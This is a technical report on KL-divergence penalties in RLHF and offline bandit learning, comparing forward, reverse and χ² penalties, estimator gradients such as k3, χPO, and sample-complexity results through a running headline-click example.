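InstructGPT performed poorly with β = 0, but its reward came from a fitted model. According to Lambert, developers of reasoning models, whose answers a program can check, often dropped the penalty to improve learning. He shows a training run of OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, with β = 0. The reward kept rising over about a million episodes, while the KL from the reference rose and then fluctuated with no sign of collapse. He and colleagues also cite work from 2025 that omitted the reference for verifiable rewards, and conclude that whether to include one depends on the task.

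The headline example shows why a checked reward makes this possible. If the site kept displaying headlines and recording clicks, a policy that moved toward C would soon display C many times and learn that its click rate is 0.1. The last column of the sweep would then apply, and the best β would be 0. This requires the learner to try the actions it favors and to receive correct rewards for them. RLHF with a fixed reward model meets the first requirement but not the second. A checking program can also be wrong, for example if it accepts a correct final answer reached by faulty reasoning, and trying more responses doesn't correct that either.

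By 2026, developers were also omitting the penalty when training models to use tools over many steps. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. He and his colleagues found that a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they chose β = 0.

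These recipes still constrain the policy, but they keep it close to the policy that generated the responses instead of the initial model. The generating and training policies can differ because the software that generates responses can assign slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model, and because training may use responses from a slightly older version of the policy. Tool-using agents may take more than 20 turns, and in TMax, training was stable below 5 turns and increasingly unstable beyond 10. Lambert says that drift from the generating policy is now the main problem, more than drift from the initial model. Several recent methods therefore ignore the gradient for tokens on which the generating and training policies differ too much. Their purpose is closer to that of constraints in bandit learning, where data from one policy becomes unreliable for training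 another, than to the original purpose of the penalty in RLHF.

The success of β = 0 supports the view that the penalty in RLHF mainly served to limit the effect of errors in the reward model. It fits less well with the Bayesian account of Korbak and colleagues, in which the penalty belongs in the objective even when the reward is correct. But they were concerned with the loss of variety, and a rising reward doesn't show whether a model still produces varied answers. The TMax result also shows that a penalty can stabilize training when the reward is checked. A learner with only a fixed log can't follow these recipes, because it can't display C again and learn that the first click was luck.

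## Which direction of KL to penalize

The two directions of KL require different samples. Logged actions are enough to penalize forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), so the imitation terms in bandit learning use it. When the log also records the probability of every available action, Ma and colleagues sum over all actions in each context instead of using only the one taken.

Estimating reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), requires actions sampled from the learned policy and the reference policy's probability for each one. If a website logs only the probability of the headline it showed, it won't have the reference probabilities of other headlines the new policy would show. RLHF has both the samples and the probabilities, but a forward-KL penalty would normally require a second set of responses, sampled from the reference model.

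These are reasons of convenience, but the direction also changes which policy is best.

### Penalizing and fitting

Training can use a KL divergence in two places. A KL penalty in the objective helps determine the ideal policy, and a second KL can measure how well a network matches that policy. The two KLs need not have the same direction.

With a reverse-KL penalty, the ideal policy is the exponentially tilted policy π*. Maximizing the objective directly, as RLHF does, also fits the network to π* by reverse KL, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) notes. The alternative is to minimize

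KL(π*‖π) = −(1/Z) E_{y∼π_ref}[exp(r(y)/β) log π(y)] + constant,

which is imitation of the reference policy's actions with more weight on those with high rewards. Advantage-weighted regression does this, so its penalty is a reverse KL and its fit a forward KL. It aims for the tilted policy but needs only logged actions. *FERPO* (2026) combines the directions in the same way for continuous actions, with an entropy bonus added to the reverse-KL penalty. Methods that sample many responses, keep the best ones and fine-tune on them are also approximate forward-KL fits.

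If the network can represent π* exactly, both fits have the same optimum. Otherwise they can differ greatly. Suppose that, for the drivers who steer left or right around an obstacle, half the recorded actions center on −1 and half on +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Suppose also that the network outputs a single Gaussian. The forward-KL fit has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.02, so it often steers into the obstacle. The reverse-KL fit centers on either −1 or +1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its reverse KL is 0.69, but its forward KL is 24 because half of the recorded actions are very improbable under it.

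*TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets* (2022) uses reverse KL for this reason, on data from several policies. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) notes that flexible diffusion and flow models may reduce the difference between the two fits, though results can still differ in practice.

### The best policy under a forward-KL penalty

With a forward-KL penalty, the objective is E_{y∼π}[r(y)] − β KL(π_ref‖π). Without the part that doesn't depend on π, this is

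Σ_y { π(y) r(y) + β π_ref(y) log π(y) }.

The probabilities must sum to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for that condition, setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = λ,

and therefore

π(y) = β π_ref(y)/[λ − r(y)].

All probabilities must be positive, so λ must be larger than the highest reward. Their sum falls as λ rises, so exactly one value of λ makes the sum equal to 1, and a binary search finds that value.

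Under reverse KL, the optimal policy multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z. Under forward KL, the multiplier is β/(λ − r), which can be extremely large for the action with the highest reward (C in the headline log) because λ can be very close to that reward.

| β | C under reverse KL | True reward | C under forward KL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.501 | 0.019 | 0.501 |
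| 0.65 | 0.021 | 0.510 | 0.035 | 0.506 |
| 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.518 | 0.077 | 0.496 |
| 0.2 | 0.091 | 0.550 | 0.577 | 0.284 |
| 0.1 | 0.382 | 0.451 | 0.787 | 0.193 |

At β = 0.2, λ is 1.0035, and C gets a probability of 0.58 under forward KL, compared with 0.09 under reverse KL. But the two penalties aren't equally strong at the same β, so comparing the best result each can reach is fairer. Reverse KL reaches about 0.55 near β = 0.19, and forward KL about 0.51 near β = 0.65. A forward-KL penalty weak enough to let the policy move from A to B also lets it move to C.

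If C had its correct score of 0.1, the two penalties would give almost the same result at β = 0.2, 0.594 for reverse KL and 0.591 for forward KL. The difference in the table therefore comes from overrating this rare action. If C's true click rate were 0.9 and the log showed this, the result at β = 0.2 would be 0.70 for forward KL and only 0.61 for reverse KL. Forward KL gives a rare action with a high score much more probability than reverse KL does, which helps only if the score is right.

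### Probability outside the data

Forward KL weights each log ratio by the reference probability, so an action that the reference policy never takes contributes nothing, however often the new policy takes it. The penalty rises only because the other actions become less likely. If the new policy gives such an action probability m and scales the reference probabilities of the other actions by 1 − m, the forward KL is −log(1 − m), or 0.69 when m = 0.5. The reverse KL is infinite for any positive m.

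Suppose the logging policy had never shown C and the website guessed that its click rate was 1. With β = 0.2, the reverse-KL solution never shows C, while the forward-KL solution shows it 57 percent of the time. The results are almost the same if the logging policy shows C once in a million visits: the probability of showing C is 0.00001 under reverse KL and 0.57 under forward KL. Language models give most possible responses tiny probabilities, so an inflated score for one of them would do far more harm under forward KL.

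This complicates the theory of learning with a forward-KL penalty. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, note that for rewards between 0 and 1 and β below 1, the data may not determine the best policy if the reference policy, which produced the data, never takes some actions. They therefore assume that the reference policy gives every action positive probability, or they exclude the actions it never takes.

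Even then, a very rare action could require a very large log. A common proof technique relies on the penalty's curvature around its minimum. For reverse KL this curvature has a fixed lower limit, but for forward KL it shrinks in proportion to the smallest reference probability, which is 0.01 in the headline log. A curvature-based bound for forward KL would therefore require good data on every action.

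Zhao and colleagues avoid this by using estimates r̂ that never exceed the true rewards r. The learned policy's shortfall is then at most

(2/β) E_{y∼π_ref}{ [π*(y)/π_ref(y)]² [r(y) − r̂(y)]² },

where π* is the best policy under the forward-KL penalty. Only the coverage of π* appears in this bound, and the squared error shrinks like 1/n. The number of records needed for a shortfall of ε therefore grows like 1/ε, so halving the shortfall takes twice as many records. The previous analysis of forward KL required four times as many and broader coverage. They also prove that no method can improve on the 1/ε rate in general, and that the rate returns to 1/ε² as β becomes very small. Reverse KL has similar rates.

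The shortfall is measured in the penalized objective, not in clicks. The theorem also doesn't cover the policies in the table above, because C's estimate of 1.0 is higher than its true rate. To make such overestimates unlikely, the algorithm first subtracts a margin from every estimate. For the headline log, at 95 percent confidence, the margins are 0.52 for A, 0.81 for B and 4.4 for C. Each margin exceeds its estimate, so the algorithm sets all three estimates to zero and returns the logging policy.

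Reverse KL has the opposite weakness, since it can become very large when the reference is too confident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied behavior policies fitted to demonstrations, holding the policy's average actions fixed at a level that earned 60 percent of the best possible return and varying only its spread. As the spread approached zero, the KL term and the gradients exploded, training became unstable, and returns fell or stopped improving. For example, if a Gaussian learned policy has standard deviation 0.1 and its mean is 0.1 away from the reference's, both divergences are 0.5 when the reference's standard deviation is also 0.1. When the reference's standard deviation is 0.01, the reverse KL is 97 and the forward KL is only 2.3.

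### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering, where a mode is a region of high probability. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators to produce varied results, gives the usual explanation. Forward KL goes to infinity as the policy's probability for any action in the reference's support goes to zero, whereas an action the policy has dropped contributes zero to reverse KL. *TMPO* concludes that a policy can collapse to a single mode under reverse KL without penalty.

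That conclusion is too strong, because dropping an action makes the remaining ones more likely, and reverse KL penalizes that increase. With two equally likely modes, dropping one incurs a penalty of log 2, or 0.69. Forward KL also protects rare actions only weakly. If the logging policy takes action C 1 time in 100, a policy with a forward KL of only 0.1 from it can take C about 1 time in 6 million.

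*TMPO* also uses Pinsker's inequality to guarantee that a forward KL below δ keeps every probability within √(δ/2) of its target. But the same inequality holds for reverse KL, so the guarantee doesn't favor either direction.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The textbook description applies to fitting a restricted model, like the single Gaussian for the drivers, to a fixed target. In reward maximization, changing the direction of the penalty also changes the target. They also prove that following the gradient of the forward-KL objective isn't equivalent to a forward-KL fit to any fixed target, so its behavior need not match the textbook description.

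Under a reverse-KL penalty, the best policy's probabilities for two responses satisfy

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β.

If two responses are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better one becomes e^100 (about 10^43) times as likely as the other. With a penalty this weak, almost any difference in reward leaves a single mode. Responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference, so if one correct proof is a hundred times rarer than another, it stays a hundred times rarer however weak the penalty is. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proves the same for forward KL, where responses with equal rewards have their reference probabilities multiplied by the same factor.

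When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which response is more likely. C becomes more likely than B when β falls below 0.3/log 29 ≈ 0.089 under reverse KL, or below 0.33 under forward KL. Either penalty can produce a policy with one mode or several, depending on β and the reward scale.

GX-Chen and colleagues therefore change the rewards. Among the responses that score above a threshold, they pick z, the one with the highest probability under the reference, and replace the reward of every other response above the threshold with r(z) + β log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]. Under reverse KL, all the responses above the threshold then have equal probability in the solution. The researchers report better quality and more variety with either direction of KL, both for language models and for models that design molecules.

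The method depends on correct scores, because the reference no longer protects against scoring errors above the threshold. In the headline log, with a threshold of 0.6 and β = 0.2, B and C would each get a probability of 0.39, and the true reward would be 0.40 instead of 0.55.

Reverse KL can still drop modes if the network can't represent the tilted policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes this when the reward is 1 for a valid response and 0 for an invalid one. Suppose the network can reach a varied policy with 95 percent valid responses and a KL of 0.5, or a repetitive one with 99 percent valid responses and a KL of 3. The repetitive policy has the higher penalized reward when β is below 0.04/2.5, or 0.016. The paper predicts, qualitatively, that lowering β causes a large loss of variety for a small gain in validity.

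Other recent papers disagree about how much the direction matters. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that the focus on reverse KL has led researchers to overlook other divergences that could preserve varied answers in training with verifiable rewards. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that neither direction preserves varied solution strategies, and that forward KL is vulnerable to excessive rewards, as the example of C also suggests. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because forward KL kept the answers too random. GX-Chen's results describe exact solutions, so they may miss effects of the direction on a network whose training stops early.

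Models tend to lose more of their old abilities in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning. The textbook labels might lead one to expect the opposite, since supervised fine-tuning is a forward-KL fit to its training data. Lambert explains that covering the new data means taking probability away from old behavior, while reinforcement learning can move probability among responses that the model already produces for the new task and leave the rest alone.

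### The fine-tuning term in DPO

Developers sometimes add a fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, which rewards the policy for giving high probability to responses from the reference model. Its average is

E_{y∼π_ref}[log π(y|x)] = −KL(π_ref‖π) + constant,

so the term is a forward-KL penalty. If developers fine-tune on the preferred responses instead, the penalty is toward the distribution of those responses.

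In the earlier example with one comparison between A and B, the policies (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) and (0.03, 0.06, 0.91) had the same DPO loss. Their forward KL values are 0.36 and 2.62, so the fine-tuning term favors the first. Among all policies that give B twice the probability of A, forward KL is lowest for (0.33, 0.66, 0.01), which leaves C's probability at its reference value.

Three 2024 papers, with Liu, Cen and Fisch as first authors, justify the term as a form of pessimism. The argument starts from the many reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well. For any reward function r, let π_r be its tilted policy. By the formula for the implicit reward, the reference model's average reward is β log Z − β KL(π_ref‖π_r). The highest possible penalized reward is β log Z, so the most that optimization can gain over the reference is

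β log Z − E_{π_ref}[r] = β KL(π_ref‖π_r).

Minimizing forward KL along with the DPO loss therefore selects a reward function that fits the comparisons but allows little improvement over the reference. A pessimistic method would instead choose the policy with the best worst-case result across plausible reward functions. The two approaches agree only if we can swap the order of maximizing over policies and minimizing over reward functions, which requires convexity.

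Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the guarantees for this method rely on convexity conditions that language models don't satisfy. They prove that without convexity the method can fail even when the data cover the best policy well.

A small example shows how such a failure can happen. Suppose the reference shows A and B almost half the time each and C once in a thousand visits, with true click rates of 0.69, 0.70 and 0.10. The developer has 100 comparisons and can choose between only two policies:

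| Policy (A, B, C) | Forward KL | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010, 0.989, 0.001 | 1.61 | 0.70 |
| 0.250, 0.250, 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

In 82 percent of such data sets, C never appears. Since annotators like A and B almost equally, A wins at least half of its comparisons with B about half the time. The second policy, which treats A and B alike, then has the lower DPO loss. It also has the lower forward KL, so the combined loss selects it whatever the weight on the fine-tuning term, even though the first policy has a coverage ratio of only 2. Making C rarer and the rates of A and B closer produces the same failure in larger data sets. If the developer could choose any policy, the fine-tuning term would keep C at its reference probability and the policy would earn at least 0.69.

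Huang and colleagues note a surprising contrast with online learning, where reversing the sign of the fine-tuning term encourages the policy to move away from the reference and gives a method whose guarantees don't require convexity. An online learner can collect labels for the responses it tries, so it can correct estimates that were too optimistic.

### When the code penalizes the other direction

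A training program may penalize a different direction from the one in the paper that describes it. To estimate reverse KL, the program samples a response y from the policy and computes the ratio u = π_ref(y)/π(y). Three estimators are common:

k₁ = −log u,

k₂ = ½(log u)²,

k₃ = u − 1 − log u.

The average of u under the policy is 1, so k₁ and k₃ both average to the reverse KL. Developers often prefer k₃ because it is never negative and usually varies less. For the policy that writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, k₁ is −0.56, 0.32 and 3.00, while k₃ is 0.19, 0.05 and 2.05, and both average 0.50.

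Many programs add k₃ to the loss and let automatic differentiation compute its gradient. This treats the sampled response as fixed, although changing the policy also changes which responses it samples. The resulting gradient is

∇k₃ = (1 − u) ∇log π(y),

E_{y∼π}[∇k₃] = −Σ_y π_ref(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

The second line uses the fact that ∇log π(y) averages to zero under π. The estimator's value is an unbiased estimate of reverse KL, but its gradient is that of forward KL. With the estimated rewards from the headline log and β = 0.2, a program that uses this gradient would converge to showing C 58 percent of the time, not the 9 percent its developer expected.

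When the policy favors a response much more than the reference does, the correct gradient weights that response by log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], which keeps growing as the policy moves away from the reference. The k₃ gradient weights it by 1 − u, which never exceeds 1. For headline C in the policy above, the correct weight is 3.00 and the k₃ weight is 0.95.

The same calculation gives an average gradient of zero for k₁, so adding k₁ to the loss contributes only noise. It gives the correct gradient of reverse KL for k₂, even though k₂ is a biased estimate of the KL's value.

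Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found the k₃ loss in popular open-source projects and in published pseudocode, including that of GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. They call the loss a bug because the penalty comes entirely from the term u − 1, which is there only to reduce variance. Removing that term would leave the estimate unbiased but eliminate the penalty. In a test with 100 actions, the k₃ loss converged to the forward-KL solution rather than the tilted policy. (They use the names "forward" and "reverse" the other way round than this report does.)

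For text, even the label "forward KL" is only approximately right. Programs usually compute k₃ for each token, so the average gradient is that of the forward KL for the next token, given preceding text sampled from the learned policy. The forward KL for whole responses would use preceding text sampled from the reference. Token losses also leave out how the choice of one token affects the divergence at later tokens.

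The practical effect depends on how far the policy is from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001. The k₃ loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at the same KL, probably because the two directions of KL are nearly equal close to the reference. They then trained the model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the divergence was large at the start. The correct token gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while the k₃ loss made little progress. Gradients that accounted for whole responses reduced it fastest.

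In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) also tested the other common placement, which treats the KL estimate as a fixed number and subtracts it from the reward. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, using the initial model as the reference.

| Estimator | Placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | Reward | Correct | Stable |
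| k₁ | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| k₃ | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| k₃ | Loss | Biased | Stable |

Using k₁ in the reward, as RLHF with PPO traditionally does, also gave better results, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task. With k₁ in the loss, training of the Llama model was unstable at three of the four values of β.

The algebra suggests why k₃ failed in the reward. For a single choice, its average gradient there is

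∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

The program therefore lowers reverse KL while raising forward KL. Near the reference, these two effects almost cancel, so there is hardly any constraint. Using k₃ in both the reward and the loss would remove the unwanted forward KL part, and Shah and colleagues note that this recovers the correct gradient.

When the responses come from an older version of the policy, none of these placements gives the correct gradient. Shah and colleagues describe a correction for single tokens by Zhang and colleagues, which multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled. Differentiating through this ratio supplies the missing part of the gradient. Extending this to whole responses requires multiplying the ratios of all tokens, which makes the estimate very noisy for long responses. Shah and colleagues still found that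 a KL penalty could stabilize training on old responses.

The best estimator also depends on the model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) trained language models that generate text by gradually filling in masked words. These models can only approximate a response's log probability, and k₃ magnifies fluctuations in that approximation because it exponentiates the log ratio. In these tests, k₂ gave stable estimates and gradients throughout training.

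## Whether a KL penalty accounts for uncertainty in the data

A pessimistic learner lowers each estimated reward by the uncertainty of that estimate before optimizing. A KL penalty has a similar effect when the reference policy produced the data, because a policy far from the reference usually takes actions that are rare in the data. But the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas the error in a policy's estimated reward can grow much faster.

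### Two policies at the same KL

A policy that always shows headline B has a KL divergence of 1.24 nats from the logging policy. So does a policy that shows C 41.5 percent of the time and keeps A and B in their old proportion. A KL penalty therefore penalizes them equally, although the log has 29 displays of B and only one of C.

The two policies differ greatly in their mean squared importance weight. Write w for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). The average of w² over actions drawn from the reference is 3.4 for the first policy and 17.6 for the second. In bandit learning, this quantity limits the variance of importance-weighted estimates. It also limits how much a faulty reward model can mislead the learner. Let r̂ be the estimated reward, r the true reward, and δ² the mean squared difference between them over actions from the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the overestimate of a policy's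 value is

E_π[r̂ − r] = E_ref[w(r̂ − r)] ≤ δ √E_ref[w²].

In the headline log, only C's estimate is wrong, by 0.9, so δ = √(0.01 × 0.9²) = 0.09. The reverse-KL solution at β = 0.1 is 1.59 nats from the reference and has a mean squared weight of 15.7. The inequality therefore limits the overestimate to at most 0.36, and the actual overestimate is 0.34.

### A χ² penalty

The χ² divergence measures distance by the squared ratio:

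D_χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ E_ref[(w − 1)²].

This is half the Pearson divergence that appears in the analysis of CQL, and the mean squared weight equals 1 + 2D_χ². A product xy is never larger than x²/(2β) + βy²/2, so the overestimate is at most δ²/(2β) + β/2 + βD_χ². Rearranging gives

E_π[r] ≥ E_π[r̂] − β D_χ²(π‖π_ref) − [β/2 + δ²/(2β)].

The bracket is the same for every policy, so a learner that maximizes the estimated reward minus the χ² penalty also maximizes a guaranteed lower bound on the true reward. This makes the penalty a form of pessimism. Huang and colleagues base their method on this property.

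A KL penalty is not guaranteed to offset a reward model's errors on actions that are rare in the data. Suppose the logging policy takes an action once in 10,000 visits, and the model scores it 1 although its true reward is 0. If the other scores are right, the model's root-mean-square error under the logging policy, δ, is only 0.01. With β = 0.01, the KL penalty for always taking this action is 0.09, which still leaves it a score of about 0.91. The χ² penalty, β/2 times the χ² divergence, is about 50.

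The best policy under a χ² penalty has the ratios

π(y)/π_ref(y) = max{0, 1 + [r̂(y) − λ]/β},

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The ratio grows linearly with the reward, whereas under reverse KL it grows exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ratio can't exceed 1 + 1/β under χ², compared with exp(1/β) under reverse KL. At β = 0.1 these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

| β | C under reverse KL | True reward | C under χ² | True reward |
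|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.501 | 0.015 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.091 | 0.550 | 0.035 | 0.566 |
| 0.1 | 0.382 | 0.451 | 0.061 | 0.649 |
| 0.05 | 0.933 | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.645 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.323 | 0.506 |

The best value over all β is about 0.66 for χ² and 0.55 for reverse KL. The choice of β also matters less for χ². The χ² policy still earns more than the logging policy at β = 0.01, while the reverse-KL policy earns less than the logging policy at β = 0.1 and below.

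A rare action can also be good. In the earlier log of 100,000 visits, C's true click rate was 0.9, and about 1,000 displays confirmed it. At β = 0.05, reverse KL gives a click rate of 0.83 and χ² gives 0.71. To show C half the time, β has to fall to 0.06 under reverse KL but to 0.004 under χ². The χ² penalty depends on C's share of the log, so at a given share it is equally large whether C was displayed once or a thousand times.

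The χ² penalty becomes too cautious as the log grows unless the learner lowers β. With 100,000 visits, sampling noise gives a δ of about 0.002. If the learner sets β equal to δ, which minimizes the bracket in the lower bound, the χ² policy shows C 87 percent of the time and earns 0.87.

### χ²-preference optimization

Developers could fit a reward model and subtract a χ² penalty during training. Huang's group instead changes one line of DPO. DPO's implicit reward is β log w, where the logarithm comes from the derivative of the KL divergence. χ²-preference optimization (χPO) replaces log w with the link function

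φ(w) = w + log w,

so the loss for one comparison becomes

−log σ( β[φ(w⁺) − φ(w⁻)] ),

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the ratios for the preferred and the rejected response. The algorithm also clips the difference in implicit rewards to a fixed range.

The logarithm remains because the derivation needs it. Under a pure χ² penalty, the policy can give zero probability to an action the reference takes, as happens to headline A when β is below 0.093. The inversion that turns a policy into a reward model then fails, because the policy no longer determines that action's reward. Adding a KL penalty keeps every probability positive. The derivative of the combined penalty is w + log w. Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee for any positive weight on the KL part up to 1.

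In the earlier example where the only comparison favored B over A, the policies (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) and (0.03, 0.06, 0.91) had the same DPO loss. With β = 1, their χPO losses are 0.04 and 0.16, so χPO favors the first. A policy that shows C 91 percent of the time can match the lower loss only by making B about eight times as likely as A, compared with twice as likely under the first policy.

The link function also makes it easier to rule out such policies by limiting the implicit rewards. At β = 0.1, DPO's implicit reward under the second policy is 0.77 higher for C than for A, which is a possible difference between two click rates. Under χPO the difference is 9.9, which is impossible because click rates lie between 0 and 1. If the developer allows only policies whose implicit rewards stay in a plausible range, that limit excludes the second policy under χPO but not under DPO.

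### The guarantee and the choice of β

The lower bound on true reward also gives a guarantee against any other policy the developer might have wanted. If C_π is the mean squared weight of that comparison policy, the learned policy falls short of it by at most

δ√C_π + βC_π/2 + δ²/(2β).

The second term is the reward lost to too much caution, and the third comes from overoptimization. Their sum is smallest at β = δ/√C_π, where it equals 2δ√C_π. For the policy that always shows B in the headline log, this gives β = 0.048 and guarantees that the shortfall is at most 0.33, while the actual shortfall is 0.06.

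The theorem for χPO has the same three terms, up to constants. It assumes that the reference produced the responses, that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the implicit rewards are bounded, and that the network can represent the best policy under the combined penalty. The squared error δ² then falls like 1/n with n comparisons, but it includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, which Huang and colleagues describe as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. The data need to cover only the comparison policy, whereas DPO's guarantee requires coverage of every policy the learner might choose.

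The best β depends on C_π, which the developer doesn't know. If the developer sets β in proportion to 1/√n and ignores C_π, the guarantee still holds for all comparison policies at once, but the shortfall grows with C_π instead of √C_π. The paper proves that when the policies come from a class of reward models, some β achieves the √C_π rate for all of those policies, but it says it is unclear how to find that β from data.

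An example with four actions shows why DPO needs a larger β. The reference takes a safe action half the time and each of two rare actions once in 2n draws on average. The safe action has reward ½, one of the rare actions has reward 1, and the other two actions have reward 0. The chance that neither rare action appears in n comparisons stays above a fixed level as n grows, and when neither appears, the learner may assign the high reward to the wrong one. For n = 10,000 and β = 0.054, DPO then takes this zero-reward action half the time, although the reference takes it once in 20,000 draws. χPO limits the ratio of the learned policy to the reference, which keeps the action's probability below 1 in 1,000.

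The value 0.054 is 1/(2 log n). At that β, exp(1/β) equals n², which more than offsets the action's rarity. A β about twice as large would work in this example, but the paper uses a more elaborate construction to show that no β works for DPO. For χPO, a β proportional to 1/√n keeps the shortfall relative to the safe action at about 1/√n.

### A test on summaries

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts. Both methods started from a model with 1 billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged the resulting summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates averaged over three training runs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

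| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the standard setting, with β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. With more epochs or a smaller β, DPO deteriorates much more than χPO. But the same β doesn't constrain both methods equally, since χPO adds another term to the KL penalty, and χPO's policy also stayed closer to the reference in KL. The experiment is therefore better evidence that χPO tolerates a badly chosen β than that it produces better summaries once a developer has tuned both methods. The paper calls the experiments preliminary.

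The guarantee also depends on the Bradley–Terry model. For preferences that no reward function can represent, such as circular ones, the natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average. The same paper constructs two problems in which the data cover such a policy within a ratio of 2, and proves that every algorithm makes an error of at least 1/8 on one of them, however many comparisons it has.

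### Fast rates with a pessimistic reward

Other theory favors reverse KL. In a 2025 analysis of offline bandits, Zhao and colleagues prove that a learner can come within ε of the best regularized policy with a number of records proportional to 1/ε. Learning to maximize reward alone generally requires a number proportional to 1/ε². The data again need to cover only the optimal policy under the penalty. Zhao and colleagues also prove that some dependence on this coverage is unavoidable with reverse KL.

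Their algorithm accounts for uncertainty separately from the KL penalty. It fits a reward function, subtracts a margin from each estimate, and then computes the exponentially tilted policy from the reduced estimates. The margin is large for actions on which two plausible reward functions could disagree even though they agree on most of the data. If each action's reward is estimated separately, the margin is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of records of that action.

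In a version for such problems by Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, the margin for an action with N records is

√[4 log(2SA/p)/N],

where S is the number of contexts, A the number of actions, and p the allowed probability of failure. For p = 0.05, the headline log has the same margins as in the forward-KL algorithm, but this version doesn't raise negative scores to zero. A and B therefore have almost equal scores, and C's is −3.4. At β = 0.1, the policy shows A and B with probabilities 0.69 and 0.31, almost never shows C, and earns 0.49. With 10,000 visits and accurate averages, the margins are a tenth as large and the policy earns 0.66. Unlike a χ² penalty with a fixed β, the margin falls as records of an action accumulate.

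The fast rate also uses a lenient measure of error. By the derivation of the tilted policy π*, the regularized objective equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π*), so a policy's shortfall is

J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*).

This is a distance from the tilted policy, which may earn far less than the best policy. With β = 1, the policy learned from the headline log without a margin is within 0.005 of the regularized objective's optimum, even though C's score is wrong by 0.9. That policy earns 0.50, while always showing B earns 0.70.

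If the learned policy is within ε of the optimum on the regularized objective, its true reward falls short of a comparison policy's by at most ε plus β times the comparison policy's KL from the reference. For the policy that always shows B, the second term is 1.24β, so β must shrink along with ε to guarantee nearly the same true reward. The number of records in the theorem grows like 1/(βε), which becomes 1/ε² again when β is proportional to ε, so the fast rate holds for the regularized objective at a fixed β but not for true reward.

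On the regularized objective, too, a χ² penalty needs fewer assumptions than a KL penalty. Zhao and colleagues prove the 1/ε rate for a class of divergences that includes χ², with no margin or coverage condition. The difference comes from the penalty's curvature in the ratio w. The second derivative of the KL penalty is β/w, which approaches zero as w grows, so a small error in the score of a rare action can change its probability a lot. For χ² the second derivative is always β, so a reward error with mean square δ² can lower the regularized objective by at most δ²/(2β), which is 0.04 in the headline log at β = 0.1.

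### What happens as β becomes small

Ji and colleagues determine the rate for reverse KL at every β, for problems with separate estimates for each action. If C is the coverage ratio of the tilted policy and n the number of records, the algorithm's shortfall on the regularized objective is, up to constants and logarithms,

SAC/(βn) if β is above √(SAC/n), and √(SAC/n) if β is below it.

They also prove that, in either range, no algorithm can do better in the worst case. With a strong penalty, increasing the number of records tenfold reduces the shortfall to a tenth. Below the threshold, the penalty no longer speeds up learning, and the same increase reduces the shortfall only to about a third. For the headline problem with a coverage ratio of 3.4, the threshold is near β = 0.3 for 100 visits and 0.03 for 10,000, if we ignore the constants.

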